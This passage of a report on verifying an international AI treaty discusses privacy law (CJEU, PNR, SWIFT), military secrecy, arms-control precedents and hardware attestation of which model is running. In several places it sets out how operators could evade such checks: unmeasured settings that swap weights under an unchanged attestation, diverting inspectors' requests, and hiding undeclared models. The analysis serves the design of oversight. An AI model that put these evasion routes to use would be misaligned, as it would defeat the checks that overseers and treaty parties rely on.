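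The CJEU's reasoning was more permissive than its result. It treated an agreement that Parliament approves as the external equivalent of EU legislation, so a detailed AI treaty could itself supply much of the law that data protection requires. It also accepted that public security can justify serious interference with privacy. It cited 178 arrests among 28 million travellers in a year, or about one per 157,000, as evidence that the screening worked. An AI treaty would probably meet such a low standard of effectiveness.

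The Court allowed the transfer of all passengers' data. It reasoned that if the agreement had excluded some groups, dangerous travellers could have avoided screening by joining them, and that everyone who enters Canada has to submit to border checks anyway. AI inspectors could use the argument about avoidance to justify sampling from all requests, but not the argument about border checks, because asking a chatbot a question does not involve entering another country.

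The CJEU also found that the agreement left the essence of the right to private life intact, because booking records concern only certain aspects of a person's life, mainly air travel. That reasoning offers less support for transferring prompts, which can concern any aspect of a person's life.

The CJEU also objected to "general remarks", one of the agreement's 19 types of data and a field where airline staff could type anything. The Court said this gave no indication of what Canada would receive and might include information unrelated to the agreement's purpose. People can also type anything in a prompt. The drafters of an AI treaty could reply that rerunning a request requires every word of the prompt, whatever its subject, so none of the text is unrelated to the check. This seems a good answer to the objection about purpose, but it does not make the content any more predictable.

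The CJEU objected most seriously to the transfer of sensitive data. It required a "precise and particularly solid justification" for sending such data to Canada, and said that fighting terrorism and serious crime was not enough. It was concerned about discrimination, because an authority that screens travellers might treat a person's religion as a sign of risk. Inspectors who rerun prompts would not be judging the people who wrote them, so they could argue that the risk of discrimination is smaller. They would still need to justify sending sensitive data abroad, such as a patient's diagnosis, to find out which model answered.

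The Court also distinguished between passengers still in Canada and those who had left. Once a passenger had left without arousing suspicion, the Court saw not even an indirect connection between their data and the agreement's aims. Canada could keep data after departure only where objective evidence suggested a risk. By analogy, inspectors should delete a prompt once the rerun matches, because they can learn nothing more about the model from it.

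### What the EU and Canada changed

The renegotiated text, *Agreement between Canada and the European Union* (2025), forbids processing sensitive data and requires Canada to delete any it receives. It removes "general remarks" from the list but keeps three named types of supplementary and special service information. The EDPS (2024) concluded that the draft contained the necessary safeguards and recommended a strict reading of the provision that lets Canada keep data after a passenger leaves.

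The European Parliament consented in March 2025 and the Council concluded the agreement on 14 April, but Canada still had to ratify it (Wahl, 2025, *Council Concluded EU-Canada PNR Agreement*). In April 2026, nearly nine years after the Court's ruling, the EU's legal database still listed no date of entry into force. An AI treaty that failed at the same stage could be badly out of date by the time the parties repaired it.

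An AI treaty could not copy the ban on sensitive data. Canada can remove a meal preference that suggests a passenger's religion and still use the rest of the booking, but if an inspector removes the epilepsy drug from the woman's prompt, the model will give a different answer and the rerun will fail. Leaving out every record with sensitive content would open the same loophole as relying on users' consent, because an undeclared model that served hospitals could escape inspection.

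The new agreement also bars Canada from demanding data that airlines do not already collect for reservations. A treaty that made zero-retention providers start storing prompts would be more intrusive in this respect, but its inspectors might need only a small sample, whereas Canada receives data on every passenger.

### The agreement on SWIFT bank data

SWIFT, which carries messages about international payments, used to store its European data in the United States as well as in Europe. When it opened a storage centre in Switzerland, data on payments within Europe stayed in Europe, so the US needed a new agreement to obtain them, according to a European Parliament text reprinted by Mondo Visione. AI providers could cause the same problem for a treaty by moving their logs to another country.

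The Council approved an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, the day before the Lisbon Treaty gave Parliament a say in such matters. The agreement took effect on 1 February 2010, before Parliament had voted. According to Greens/EFA, a parliamentary group that opposed it, members voted 305 to 290 against postponing the vote, then 378 to 196 against the agreement. DW's *SWIFT rejected* (2010) quotes the Parliament's president, Jerzy Buzek, as saying that most members thought the agreement struck the wrong balance between security and civil liberties.

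The vote made the signed text legally void. Statewatch's *European Parliament votes down SWIFT agreement with the USA* reports that members were concerned about privacy, proportionality and reciprocity. They also wanted people to have the same rights to go to court, and to be compensated for unlawful use, as they have for data held in the EU. Reciprocity might be easier in an AI treaty if every party both inspects and submits to inspection. Inspection would still fall unequally on the parties if most of the providers, or most of the users whose prompts inspectors sample, were in one country.

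A new agreement entered into force on 1 August 2010, less than six months after the vote, according to the European Commission's *On the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022). Article 13 of the agreement requires regular joint reviews of its safeguards, controls and reciprocity provisions. According to the Commission's report on the fourth review, the review teams must include the US Treasury, the Commission and representatives of two national data protection authorities. They may also include security experts and people with judicial experience.

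The sixth review, in November 2022, was favourable. Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement* reports that the programme had produced more than 58,000 leads for investigators between 2019 and 2021. This figure is better evidence of the programme's usefulness than of its effect on privacy. The Commission based its assessment on information from the US Treasury, which runs the programme, and from Europol, the EU's police agency. Reviewers of an AI treaty should be able to examine the inspectorate's access logs themselves.

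An agreement can receive favourable reviews and still be unlawful. After the ruling on Canada, Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said that the EU's passenger and banking agreements with the United States could now face legal challenges (Corder (2017), in *EU court*).

### Clauses for an AI treaty

The new agreement with Canada says in its preamble that it is not a precedent for other arrangements. Negotiators of an AI treaty would probably still start from it, because it shows how the EU tried to meet the Court's objections.

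| Subject | The 2025 text with Canada | A possible clause in an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Legality for companies | Airlines that send data under the agreement comply with EU transfer rules | The same for model providers |
| Method | Airlines send the data and Canada cannot fetch them | Inspectors pick commitments at random and the provider submits the matching records |
| Purpose | Terrorism and serious transnational crime, with narrow exceptions | Checks on models, with no use by police, tax or immigration authorities |
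| Retention | Five years at most, with identities masked after 30 days | Deletion when a record passes, and storage of failed records until the parties settle the dispute |
| Further use | Prior approval by a court or independent body, except in urgent cases and for testing the screening models | Prior approval before anyone reads a record outside the agreed check |
| Sharing with other countries | Case by case, and normally only with countries whose protection the EU accepts | No copies for inspectors' home governments |
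| Notice | General information for all, and individual notice after further use or disclosure | Public notice of sampling, and individual notice if someone reads a record outside the agreed check |
| Supervision | Independent authorities and joint reviews, with access to systems and staff on request | The same, with data protection authorities on the review team, as for SWIFT |
| Suspension | Protections continue for data that Canada already holds | The same |

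The treaty needs precise wording on who supervises the inspectorate's handling of personal data. The 2014 draft would have let Canada choose between an independent authority and an administrative body with a "proven record of autonomy". The CJEU rejected that choice because an administrative body might take instructions from a superior. A data protection officer who reports to the inspectorate's director would probably not be independent enough either.

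The rule on sharing with other countries has an exception that the Court did not list. Canada may share data with a country that lacks recognised protection if public security faces a serious and imminent threat and that country promises in writing to protect the data. Parties to an AI treaty might want a similar exception, for instance if an inspector found plans for an attack. A broad exception would give intelligence agencies a reason to be interested in the samples.

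### Limits in China and the United States

Other governments also restrict what data may leave their territory. In China, Article 36 of the Data Security Law and Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law restrict giving stored data to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies. Whether an AI inspectorate would be such a body is debatable. It would not try cases or prosecute anyone, which suggests that it is not. But it would investigate whether a party had broken binding rules, and its findings could lead to sanctions.

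A company in Shanghai that had to decide this question alone would have good reason to refuse the inspectors until its government told it otherwise. The treaty should therefore define the inspectorate's status, and China should recognise that definition in its own law. If Chinese officials had to approve disclosures, the treaty would need to require them to approve the whole inspection programme in advance, because officials who approved records one by one could block those that might expose an undeclared model.

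A 2025 US Justice Department rule restricts transfers of bulk sensitive data to China. A sample of 1,000 conversations a day might count as bulk data, since it would total 365,000 a year and many would mention someone's health or money. Before Chinese inspectors could examine an American provider's records, the US government would have to establish that the rule permits this or create an exemption. The restriction might still apply to an inspectorate based in a neutral country if its staff included Chinese officials who could read the records.

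An inspectorate that operated in France, China and the United States would therefore need authorisation under each country's law. How much each authorisation had to cover would depend on where the text went and who could read it.

### Three ways to organise the inspection

The provider could send sampled records to the inspectorate's headquarters abroad. Inspectors could instead travel to the data centre and read the records there, or a sealed machine on site could check them and release only a pass or a fail.

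| Legal problem | Records leave the country | Inspectors read them on site | Only a result leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU transfer rules | Apply in full | Probably apply | Largely avoided if nobody abroad can reach the text |
| Orders from foreign courts | Could reach the copies | No copies abroad, though inspectors' notes may be | No text abroad |
| Remedies against an immune inspectorate | Essential | Essential | Less important, as users can turn to the provider or a national authority |
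| Chinese and American limits on exports | Most likely to apply | Depends on whether reading counts as receiving the data | Least likely to apply |
| Duties on storage and processing within the EU | Remain | Remain | Remain |

In the EDPB's view, Article 48 covers every possible way in which a company could make personal data accessible to a foreign authority. That would seem to include letting an inspector read records on site, even though no file crosses a border. A foreign official who reads the brother's letter on a screen in Lyon has had access to it and can repeat its contents at home. One could argue that the inspector's employer receives no personal data if he may report only whether the output matched, and the argument would be stronger if the treaty made it an offence to report anything else. Even so, a cautious provider would treat the visit as a transfer and insist on the full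 safeguards.

On-site reading still has advantages. The host can record which files the inspectors open and stop them from taking copies, and the provider can delete the records when the inspectors leave. The inspectorate would then have no archive that a foreign judge could order it to produce. Stored conversations can be subject to such orders, as happened in the dispute over OpenAI's logs.

Most of the transfer problem disappears if only the result of a check leaves the country. A result such as "The declared model produced this output" describes the provider's computing and normally identifies no user. The inspectors must not be able to log in remotely, since that would make the text accessible abroad again. They also must not be free to choose the question, because repeated questions such as "Does this prompt mention epilepsy?" would gradually reveal the prompt's contents. The treaty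 would have to fix the question in advance and keep account numbers and exact times out of the reply.

Failed checks are harder to handle. If the machine finds that an output does not match, the provider may blame a rounding error, and the inspectors may want to see the record to find out whether that is true. Suppose the machine wrongly rejects one correct record in 1,000. At 1,000 checks a day, it would produce about one false alarm a day, or 365 a year, which is too many to count as occasional transfers under Article 49. The treaty would then need either full safeguards for these records or a national authority that examined them and told the foreign inspectors only its conclusion. But inspectors who suspected a state of cheating would have little reason to believe its authority. With fewer false alarms, the treaty would be more reliable and easier to apply lawfully.

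## Why would intelligence agencies and armed forces object?

Data protection law protects people a record identifies. Intelligence services have more to protect, because an analyst's prompt can do damage even if it names nobody. No government has yet faced a treaty under which its classified prompts would be sampled, so the objections have to be inferred from how agencies use AI, what else they keep secret and how states have treated weapons inspectors.

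### Commercial models on classified networks

In May 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that the agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which is for information classified as secret, and Impact Level 7, a looser label for systems with the highest classifications. The department named intelligence and warfighting among the purposes. It also said that 1.3 million of its personnel had entered tens of millions of prompts in five months on GenAI.mil, its unclassified platform, but gave no such figure for the classified networks.

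Classified use had begun earlier with Anthropic's Claude, which was available to the military mainly through Maven, a platform from the data analysis company Palantir. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that the military had used Anthropic's models during the conflict with Iran and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the department began replacing its models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, who said that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September and that Maven's users now had newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. If a treaty required states to declare which models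 they run, the other parties would learn from every such change which supplier an army depends on.

The model itself may also be sensitive. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). An inspector who compared a military version with the public one could learn which tasks the public version refuses but the armed forces want a model to do.

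There is less public evidence from other countries. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help during an exercise in November 2026. An Atlantic Council analyst says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make military decisions faster than its adversaries.

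### What a prompt gives away without a name

Suppose an analyst pastes nine reports on a foreign submarine base into a classified model and asks what they leave unexplained about a new pier. An inspector later sees the prompt without the analyst's name or agency. If the text reaches the navy that owns the base, the navy learns that someone is watching the pier. It also learns which of its secrets are still safe, and can prepare false answers to the open questions. One of the reports may quote a remark that only four officers heard, which would help the navy's counter-intelligence staff identify the source.

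The number of prompts can also reveal plans. If questions about one port rise from 20 a day to 400, an operation may be near. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that even a check of the computers alone could show how quickly a state can mobilise computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work.

Model providers already learn about military and intelligence operations from their customers' use of their models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the Iranian regime had used its models to track and target US Navy ships. It also described a Chinese-linked operation that used Claude to track Uyghurs who had joined the Syrian army and to try to recruit them as spies (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). An inspectorate that sampled a defence ministry's prompts could discover similar operations by that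 ministry.

Random sampling protects an agency much less than it protects an ordinary user. If inspectors read 1,000 of 100 million daily requests, they will almost certainly never see a particular person's question about an illness. An agency has to worry about every prompt its analysts write. If it made 50,000 requests a day and inspectors read 50 of them, they would read more than 18,000 in a year.

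Agencies would still object if inspection were limited to unclassified systems. In November 2026 hackers breached a system that the CIA and at least two other American agencies use to analyse open sources. The data were unclassified, but Outlook India's *CIA Hacked* notes that some commercial datasets of this kind reveal sensitive details when combined with other information. Classified systems present a more basic difficulty because they generally have no connection to the internet, as WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) reports. A provider can send a commitment to a verifier every time its model answers, but a classified network would need a new channel to the outside to do so, and its security officers would probably see that channel as a possible leak.

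### When inspection helps the other side

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe a general trade-off in arms control between transparency and security. Inspectors need enough access to detect cheating, but that access may also show their government how to attack or overtake the inspected state.

They put this into a model with two states, one that might arm in secret and one that monitors it. Leaving out the discount for future gains, the first state will comply if

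[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. Monitoring detects a failed attempt with probability τ. S is the largest reward the monitoring state can offer for compliance, which it withdraws if it learns of cheating. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

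With the invented values λ = 0.1, G = 100, k = 2 and S = 20, the expected gain is 8. The probability in the square brackets must then be at least 0.4, so τ must be at least one third, meaning that inspections must catch at least one failed attempt in three.

In the model, access also has an upper limit, above which the monitoring state learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own arms than to keep the agreement. If that limit is lower than the access needed to deter cheating, no inspection scheme can satisfy both sides. But if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could allow full access without becoming weaker.

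Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several negotiations. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly to keep France from learning that British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Limits on large warships succeeded because spies could count the ships without inspections. A defence ministry that runs no forbidden model might likewise refuse AI inspectors to hide how few chips it has.

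The arms races studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of those races, but not how often the trade-off, rather than domestic politics or lack of interest, prevented an agreement.

In their account, the trade-off is worst where other secrets are kept in the same place as what inspectors have to check. Inference records are an extreme case. Inspectors can count a missile without seeing its guidance system, but they need the whole prompt, including any secrets in it, to rerun a request.

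### Filterability

Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, proposes a design requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system must separate evidence of compliance from everything else it might collect, and the inspected state must be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they should not have seen would not meet this requirement. Daley also wants designers to specify the adversary they have in mind and to test what leaks when someone asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data.

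His example is an agreement under which the US and China declare large training runs. Even for that agreement, he calls it conjecture that filterability can withstand a determined state. Filterability would be harder to achieve for inference, because the content that has to stay secret is also an input to the check.

Daley also warns that a state has to consider what an adversary may infer from stored data with future systems. Suppose an inspectorate keeps hourly figures on how much computing a defence ministry used in 2027, and nobody can yet interpret them. In 2035 historians publish the dates of a secret operation from that year. An analyst with better software could find the pattern that preceded the operation and look for it in current figures. Encryption would not help if the inspectorate held the key. The ministry would want the figures deleted and a way to confirm that no copy remained.

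Inspectors may not want the host to check what they collect, because a host suspected of cheating would learn which records interest them. As a compromise, the host could receive a copy of everything that leaves the site, while the inspectors keep their analysis to themselves. The host could then estimate the damage from a leak without learning what the inspectors suspect.

Daley expects these pressures to reinforce one another. A state that fears espionage gives inspectors less, which leaves more doubt about whether it complies. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite that doubt to call for stricter inspections, which makes the fear of espionage worse. He recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty the two countries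 signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required intrusive checks.

### Four precedents from arms control

The 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles comes closest to what Daley wants. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, whose first stage was identical, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes. The US first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors at their own sensitive plants on those terms. The US later proposed access to a single production site and a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Both governments knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, and accepted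 that risk.

The sensor worked because the two missiles had a physical difference it could measure. The text of an answer has no mark that reliably shows which model wrote it. AI inspectors would need a machine or a mathematical method that does the sensor's job and that both sides trust.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies more on rules for people. A member state can request a challenge inspection at any site in another member state. Under managed access, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern another way. Under the convention's Confidentiality Annex, the inspectorate must request only the minimum information it needs. Staff sign secrecy agreements lasting five years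 after they leave, and a special commission can hear disputes about breaches that involve both a member state and the organisation.

These rules persuaded states to allow foreign inspectors into military and industrial sites, at least on paper. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how managed access would work in a serious dispute between major powers. The US Congress also let the President refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. And managed access suits chemicals better than prompts, because inspectors can sample a tank while the host's screens are switched off, but they can't do a rerun with a prompt that is partly hidden.

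In its Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in force since 2009, the United States agreed to wider inspections of its nuclear activities, except where they would give the agency access to activities of direct national security significance, or to related places and information. The US decides when this exclusion applies. The standard protocol for countries without nuclear weapons has no such exclusion, although it allows managed access.

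The exclusion does little harm in the nuclear case because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the US as a nuclear-weapon state, so the IAEA does not have to show that the US has no bomb programme. An AI treaty, however, would presumably limit what the US may do. The same exclusion would then cover the computers that China most wanted to check, and China could demand its own exclusion.

The inspections of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War show what can happen when the fear of espionage is justified. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to verify that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam Hussein's Special Security Office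 was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to visit it. But it was also responsible for his personal safety, which gave him good reason to keep them out. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at the office's sites and at his palaces.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but senior American officials still took its obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and this contributed to the 2003 war. The case is also a reason not to treat every refusal as proof of cheating, although a treaty that never punished a refusal would be easy to evade.

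UNSCOM's spies had to travel with the inspectors, but an AI inspectorate might receive data every day. A foreign agency that stole one key or recruited one technician could read that data for years without anyone noticing. Coe and Vaynman note that a neutral inspectorate could in principle solve this problem entirely by reporting only whether a state complies. But each state would have to believe that the inspectorate will report violations and that no adversary has infiltrated the inspectorate.

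### Could a treaty exempt classified work?

The simplest response to these objections is to exempt classified computing from the treaty. Suppose a state has a million AI chips and may exempt 5% of them, or 50,000. If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, the exempt chips perform about 1.7×10^26 operations in 100 days. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1×10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5×10^26 to train Grok 4, released in 2025. In those 100 days, the exempt chips could repeat the GPT-4 training run eight times or complete about a third of the Grok 4 run.

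| Exempt chips | Operations in 100 days | Time to match GPT-4's training | Time to match Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5×10^24 | About 20 months | About 40 years |
| 5,000 | 1.7×10^25 | About 4 months | About 8 years |
| 50,000 | 1.7×10^26 | About 12 days | About 10 months |

These times assume that the state uses all the exempt chips for one training run and does no classified work on them meanwhile. But better training methods would let it build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a quota that was safe when the parties signed might later become unsafe.

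A quota should be a fixed number of chips that the parties review regularly, because a percentage would let the exempt computing grow with each new data centre. The parties would find it hard to agree on the number. A quota of 1,000 chips would prevent large secret training runs, but an army with 1.3 million users on its unclassified platform would probably consider it far too small for its classified work.

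The treaty could allow more chips if it also required the slow links between groups of chips that Scher and Thiergart propose. Inspectors could check the wiring of a new site before any secret data arrived. At the same speed as before, a group of 128 chips would need about 13 years to match GPT-4's training. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that happens, slow links would offer less protection. The host would also need to accept seals or repeat visits to ensure that the wiring stayed as the inspectors left it.

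Neither a quota nor slow links would control which model an exempt site runs, so a state could run a stolen model there, or one that had failed its safety tests. An exemption would be more acceptable in a treaty that mainly limits training than in one that bans certain models.

Separate sites would make any exemption easier to police. Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive places as a best practice. If classified work had its own buildings, inspectors could examine the commercial data centres without going near it. But the agencies would have to reveal where those buildings were, which would help an enemy choose targets in a war. They would also be less able to use a cloud company's spare capacity in a crisis.

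The parties could also grant each other the same exemption. Exempting an equal percentage of each state's chips would favour the state with more chips, while exempting an equal number would favour the smaller state, which could keep a larger share of its computing secret. Whether reciprocity helps depends on the treaty's purpose. If each state mainly fears falling behind the other, equal exemptions may leave both about as secure as before. If the danger is that someone loses control of a powerful model, a second exempt site only adds another place where this could happen.

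### What the United States and China have said

Neither government has agreed to inspections of this kind. In November 2026, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, President Trump said that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's name for AI. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* reports that the US government considers verification tools too immature for a treaty, but cites no official statement. NIPP, an American national security think tank, argues that arms control based on counting and capping weapons does not suit a general-purpose technology, and that China would gain if others slowed down while it tried to catch up.

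China has publicly expressed suspicion of American hardware. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote kill switches. Although the complaint was not about a treaty, it suggests that China would be reluctant to let an American chip report on what Chinese ministries were running.

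China might also ask who would see an American inspector's findings. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, has a key role in the US government's voluntary programme for testing models, and a senior official said the agency wanted access to "all" of them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). After UNSCOM, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an inspectorate with American staff would share what it learned with the agency. American officials would presumably have the same worry about Chinese staff.

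The two governments are nevertheless talking. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, in parallel statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Such an exchange would reveal little about either side's classified work, which may be why they could start there.

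Later that month Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The promise would be very hard to verify, because the best evidence of whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a model's suggestion would be in the armed forces' own inference records. The leaders may well leave it unverified. Nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University.

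## Can secure hardware show which model is running without exposing prompts?

States and users would accept inspections more easily if inspectors received evidence about the model without learning anything about users' prompts. Some chips can already produce roughly this kind of evidence because they contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that hides data from the machine's operator and can report which software it started. Technology companies use these environments to convince customers that nobody reads their prompts, and treaty inspectors could check the same reports.

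### From start-up to answer

Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* explains in detail how one such service works. Tinfoil runs openly available models for customers who want privacy. Suppose the woman who asked about her brother's epilepsy drug uses a service designed this way.

1. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine, a separate software computer on one of its servers. The processor encrypts this machine's memory, so the operator's staff and the server's other software cannot read it.

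2. As the machine starts, the processor hashes the firmware, the core of the operating system and the start-up settings. Engineers call these hashes measurements.

3. The weights load later from disk, so the processor does not measure them directly. A configuration file states the hash that the weights must have, and the measured start-up settings contain the hash of that file. The machine rejects weights that don't match. To swap the model, the operator would have to change the file, which would change the measurements.

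4. The model runs on graphics chips (GPUs). The machine checks a signed report from each GPU to confirm that it is in its protected mode, and if the check fails, the machine does not start.

5. The woman's app requests an attestation. It checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker and compares the measurements with those in a public log.

6. The attestation also vouches for an encryption key that belongs to the protected machine. The app encrypts her question so that only this machine can read it.

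An inspector can request an attestation by the same procedure as the user, without seeing the user's data, as Gloria Z points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), a post from a fellowship at MIRI. The inspector would compare the measurements with those of the model that passed its safety tests.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the attestation as

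σ = Sign_sk(Hash(code), nonce)

Here sk is a secret key inside the chip, and the nonce is a random number that the verifier has just chosen. The verifier uses the matching public key to check that the signature σ is valid for both the expected code and the nonce. Because the nonce is new each time, the operator can't reuse a report from when the machine was running the approved software.

### What the signature proves

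A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip started a particular program, and in a design like Tinfoil's it also shows which weights the program loaded. But that program could copy every prompt to a ministry, and the chip would still measure it correctly and sign the report.

Somebody therefore has to read the code. Tinfoil publishes the code that matters for security, and anyone can rebuild the machine's software and get an identical file. For billing, a protected machine sends the company a record of each request's length, time, model and customer key, but not its text. Tinfoil explains that only the code that writes these records keeps the text out. If the company changed that code, the measurements would change and the new version would appear in the public log. The log cannot prevent such a change, but it makes the change much harder to hide.

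The measurements can also miss data that affects how the software behaves. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them serious enough that attackers could have bypassed the system's privacy guarantees. Its first lesson is never to trust data outside the measurement. For example, if the software reads an unmeasured "save prompts" setting after it starts, the operator could turn that setting on without changing the attestation. The operator could use a similar setting to switch between two sets of weights, and an inspector would see the same attestation for both.

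Attestation gives inspectors more help with some of their questions than with others:

| What inspectors want to know | What attestation can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the declared model produce this output? | Which weights the machine loaded | Whether a particular past answer came from that machine |
| Did the chips do inference and not training? | That the software on this machine cannot change the weights, if reviewers have read it | What other software ran on the same chips |
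| Does declared work account for all computing? | How much work this machine recorded | Everything outside the attested machines |
| Did anyone put the model to a forbidden use? | That a filter was part of the software | Whether the filter works |

### Private services from Meta, Apple and Google

WhatsApp uses protected machines for tasks such as summarising unread messages. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), the phone first obtains an anonymous credential and connects through another company's relay, which hides its network address. A system that does not know who the user is then picks a machine. The phone checks that machine's measurements against a log, currently held at the internet company Cloudflare, and sends the request. The log also covers model weights. The protected machine does not manage storage, so it should have no lasting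 copy of the messages.

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 and promised that devices would send data only to machines that can attest to running publicly listed software (quoted in Willison, 2024). The service originally used only Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an extension to Google's data centres, using Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Apple keeps a tamper-evident list of all the Google hardware in the system and says it will publish all the software for inspection.

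Google makes a similar promise for its own service but gives outsiders less to check. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) states that no one but the user can access the user's data, not even Google. The servers check one another against reference values that Google keeps internally, so an inspector who relied on this check would be trusting the party under inspection. Google publishes hashes of the programs, and an outside auditor has reviewed the design, but in November 2025 the company was still only planning to let outside experts examine the attestation evidence.

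### What an inspector would need in addition

The woman needs to check only the machines that handle her question, but an inspector has to check every machine that serves the model. At Tinfoil, a protected machine called a router forwards requests and publishes a list of the machines it has approved for each model. Those machines restrict incoming connections, so outsiders may be unable to reach them directly. A treaty would have to give inspectors direct access.

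Inspectors would also need to review the software, which is harder at a company that keeps its methods secret. They could read the code at the company's offices, build the program there and leave with only its hash. Updates would complicate the review. Gloria Z argues that once a maker has fixed a security flaw, inspectors should immediately treat machines still running the old version as insecure. If each update needed weeks of treaty review, the provider would have to choose between running insecure and unapproved software. The treaty would probably have to let providers install urgent fixes before inspectors review them.

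Private services use anonymous routing to protect customers. It would also make it harder for a dishonest operator to recognise requests from inspectors posing as customers and divert them to a compliant machine.

### A certificate for each answer

An attestation describes a machine, but inspectors may want to know where a particular answer came from. The protected machine could sign a certificate linking the prompt, the answer, the weights and the machine's configuration. If the certificate contained commitments to the prompt and answer, an inspector could check it without reading either.

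Certificates would help when a provider keeps no text, because inspectors who arrived in March could still examine the certificates from January. Like commitments, certificates would have to reach the inspectors as soon as the model answered, and inspectors could notice a missing one only if they knew how many answers the provider had given.

No provider seems to offer a way to show which model is running without exposing prompts yet. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated the readiness of 20 methods for governing inference, mainly from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS as of May 2026. It rated certificates for each output as "requires R&D", meaning roughly five to ten years away. The nearest products sign a model's intermediate reasoning so that the provider can later confirm the model wrote it, but they do not certify the whole path from prompt to answer. Attestation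 of the machine alone was rated "near-term", or two to three years away, because cloud companies already sell the underlying technology but the major model providers had not built it into their ordinary interfaces.

These ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the 20 methods and agreed exactly on five. The timetable for certificates also looks cautious given that Anthropic has committed to a prototype that signs outputs, although a prototype might reassure customers long before it could withstand a hostile state. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Lucid Computing, Amodo and RAND were also hiring people in May 2026 to develop verification prototypes.

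Ansari found none of the 20 methods adequate when a state with advanced capabilities runs the model.

### Do privacy and verification need the same thing?

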